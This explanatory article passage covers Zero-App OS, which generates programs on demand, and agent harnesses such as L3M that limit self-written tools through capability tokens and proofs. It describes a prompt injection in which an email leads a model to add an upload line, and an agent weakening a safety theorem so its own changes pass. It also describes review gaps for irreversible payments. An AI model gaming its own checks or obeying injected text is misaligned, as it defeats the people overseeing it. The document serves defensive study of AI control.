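Zero-App OS comes close to replacing stored programs altogether. Shimizu (2026), a Japanese programmer and columnist, describes it as an operating system with no applications and no file system. When a user types "tetris", a model writes the game on the spot in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. The system takes up 113 kilobytes, plus about 2.5 gigabytes for the model, and runs without a graphics card.

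Each generated program runs with restricted access to the processor. If the program tries to use forbidden memory or an instruction that doesn't exist, the processor stops it and returns control to the operating system. An ordinary system would then close the program, but Zero-App OS sends the error to the model, which rewrites the faulty part.

The developer reports that the model produced a working program within six attempts for 18 of 73 requests (24.7%). It did much better at repairs, fixing 18 of 20 small faults on the first try. Shimizu saw the same gap when he tried the system. In a prepared demonstration, the model repaired a program that draws a fractal, but it failed six times when he asked it to write the same kind of program from scratch. At one point it subtracted 170 from a number and immediately added it back.

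The model has only about 2.5 billion parameters, so a larger one would probably do much better. A more basic limitation is that the system relies on crashes to detect faults, so it can miss errors that don't cause a crash, such as paying every supplier twice.

The failed attempts didn't crash the operating system, which returned Shimizu to the command line. The processor's restrictions and the 113 kilobytes of fixed code protected the system, and both work the same way whatever the model writes.

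Shimizu concedes that nobody wants business software that behaves differently each time, and suggests storing a generated program once someone has confirmed that it works. The company would then be back to testing an ordinary program, though one written by a model. If the company instead generated a new payment program every morning, it would have to rerun its tests each time, and the program's behavior in any case the tests missed could change from day to day.

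### Agents that extend their own harness

Agents can also write parts of the software that controls them. The Decoder's report on Ning and colleagues' review of code in agent harnesses describes several research systems that do this. AutoHarness generates code that filters out unauthorised actions. Meta-Harness uses earlier versions and their logs to search for better harnesses. Meta's "hyperagents" can edit their own procedure for improving themselves.

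The review warns that passing tests can create false confidence, because the tests may be incomplete. It recommends that every accepted action come with a record of which tests ran, what was left untested and which risks remain. Letting a harness improve itself without breaking something that worked before is still an open problem.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how an agent can write itself new tools without gaining new permissions. L3M is an Amazon harness written in Lean. When an agent starts, the harness gives it a capability token for each permission it has, such as access to one folder or a list of websites. Every operation on files or the network requires the matching token.

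Suppose the invoice assistant often looks through the records for overdue bills. It could write this procedure as a Lean program, and L3M would make three checks before adding it to the assistant's tools:

- The program contains no unsafe code, forged tokens or gaps in its proofs.
- It declares every kind of operation it uses. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
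- The assistant already has the tokens for everything the program declares.

If a stranger's email led the model to add a line that uploads the list, the program would have to declare network access. An assistant without a network token couldn't use it.

Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about individual checks in the code that L3M runs:

| What they prove | What they assume or leave open |
|---|---|
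| A file path can't lead out of the agent's folders | Links between folders, which L3M checks separately while running |
| An agent can't start another agent with wider permissions than its own | Permissions that a person adds later |
| An accepted program directly uses only approved building blocks | Whether malicious code could do damage while Lean loads it |
| The harness can restore a file the agent changed | Whether Git returns the bytes it stored |

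They don't claim to have proved that a whole session is safe, and no theorem shows that the model chose a sensible action. L3M's rules for human review could also let some payments through unchecked. It normally requires review for irreversible actions, except when a token limits where they can reach. If the company gave the assistant a token for the bank's server, a payment tool that used only that token would apparently run without review, even though nobody could take the money back.

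The restrictions also make the agent less capable. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks on a computer. With Claude Code and no permission checks, it completed 59.5% of the tasks at least once. With L3M, a command line and no review, it completed 41.7%. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance, it completed 27.0%. Without the ability to load programs it had written, it completed 24.3%, or one task fewer. The researchers hadn't tuned L3M for efficiency, so the restrictions don't account for the whole gap with Claude Code.

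Most of L3M is a Lean program that an agent could be asked to improve. If a change breaks one of the theorems, the new version doesn't build. But the agent can get it to build by weakening the theorem as well. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the agent to control the theorems and the criteria for judging its changes.
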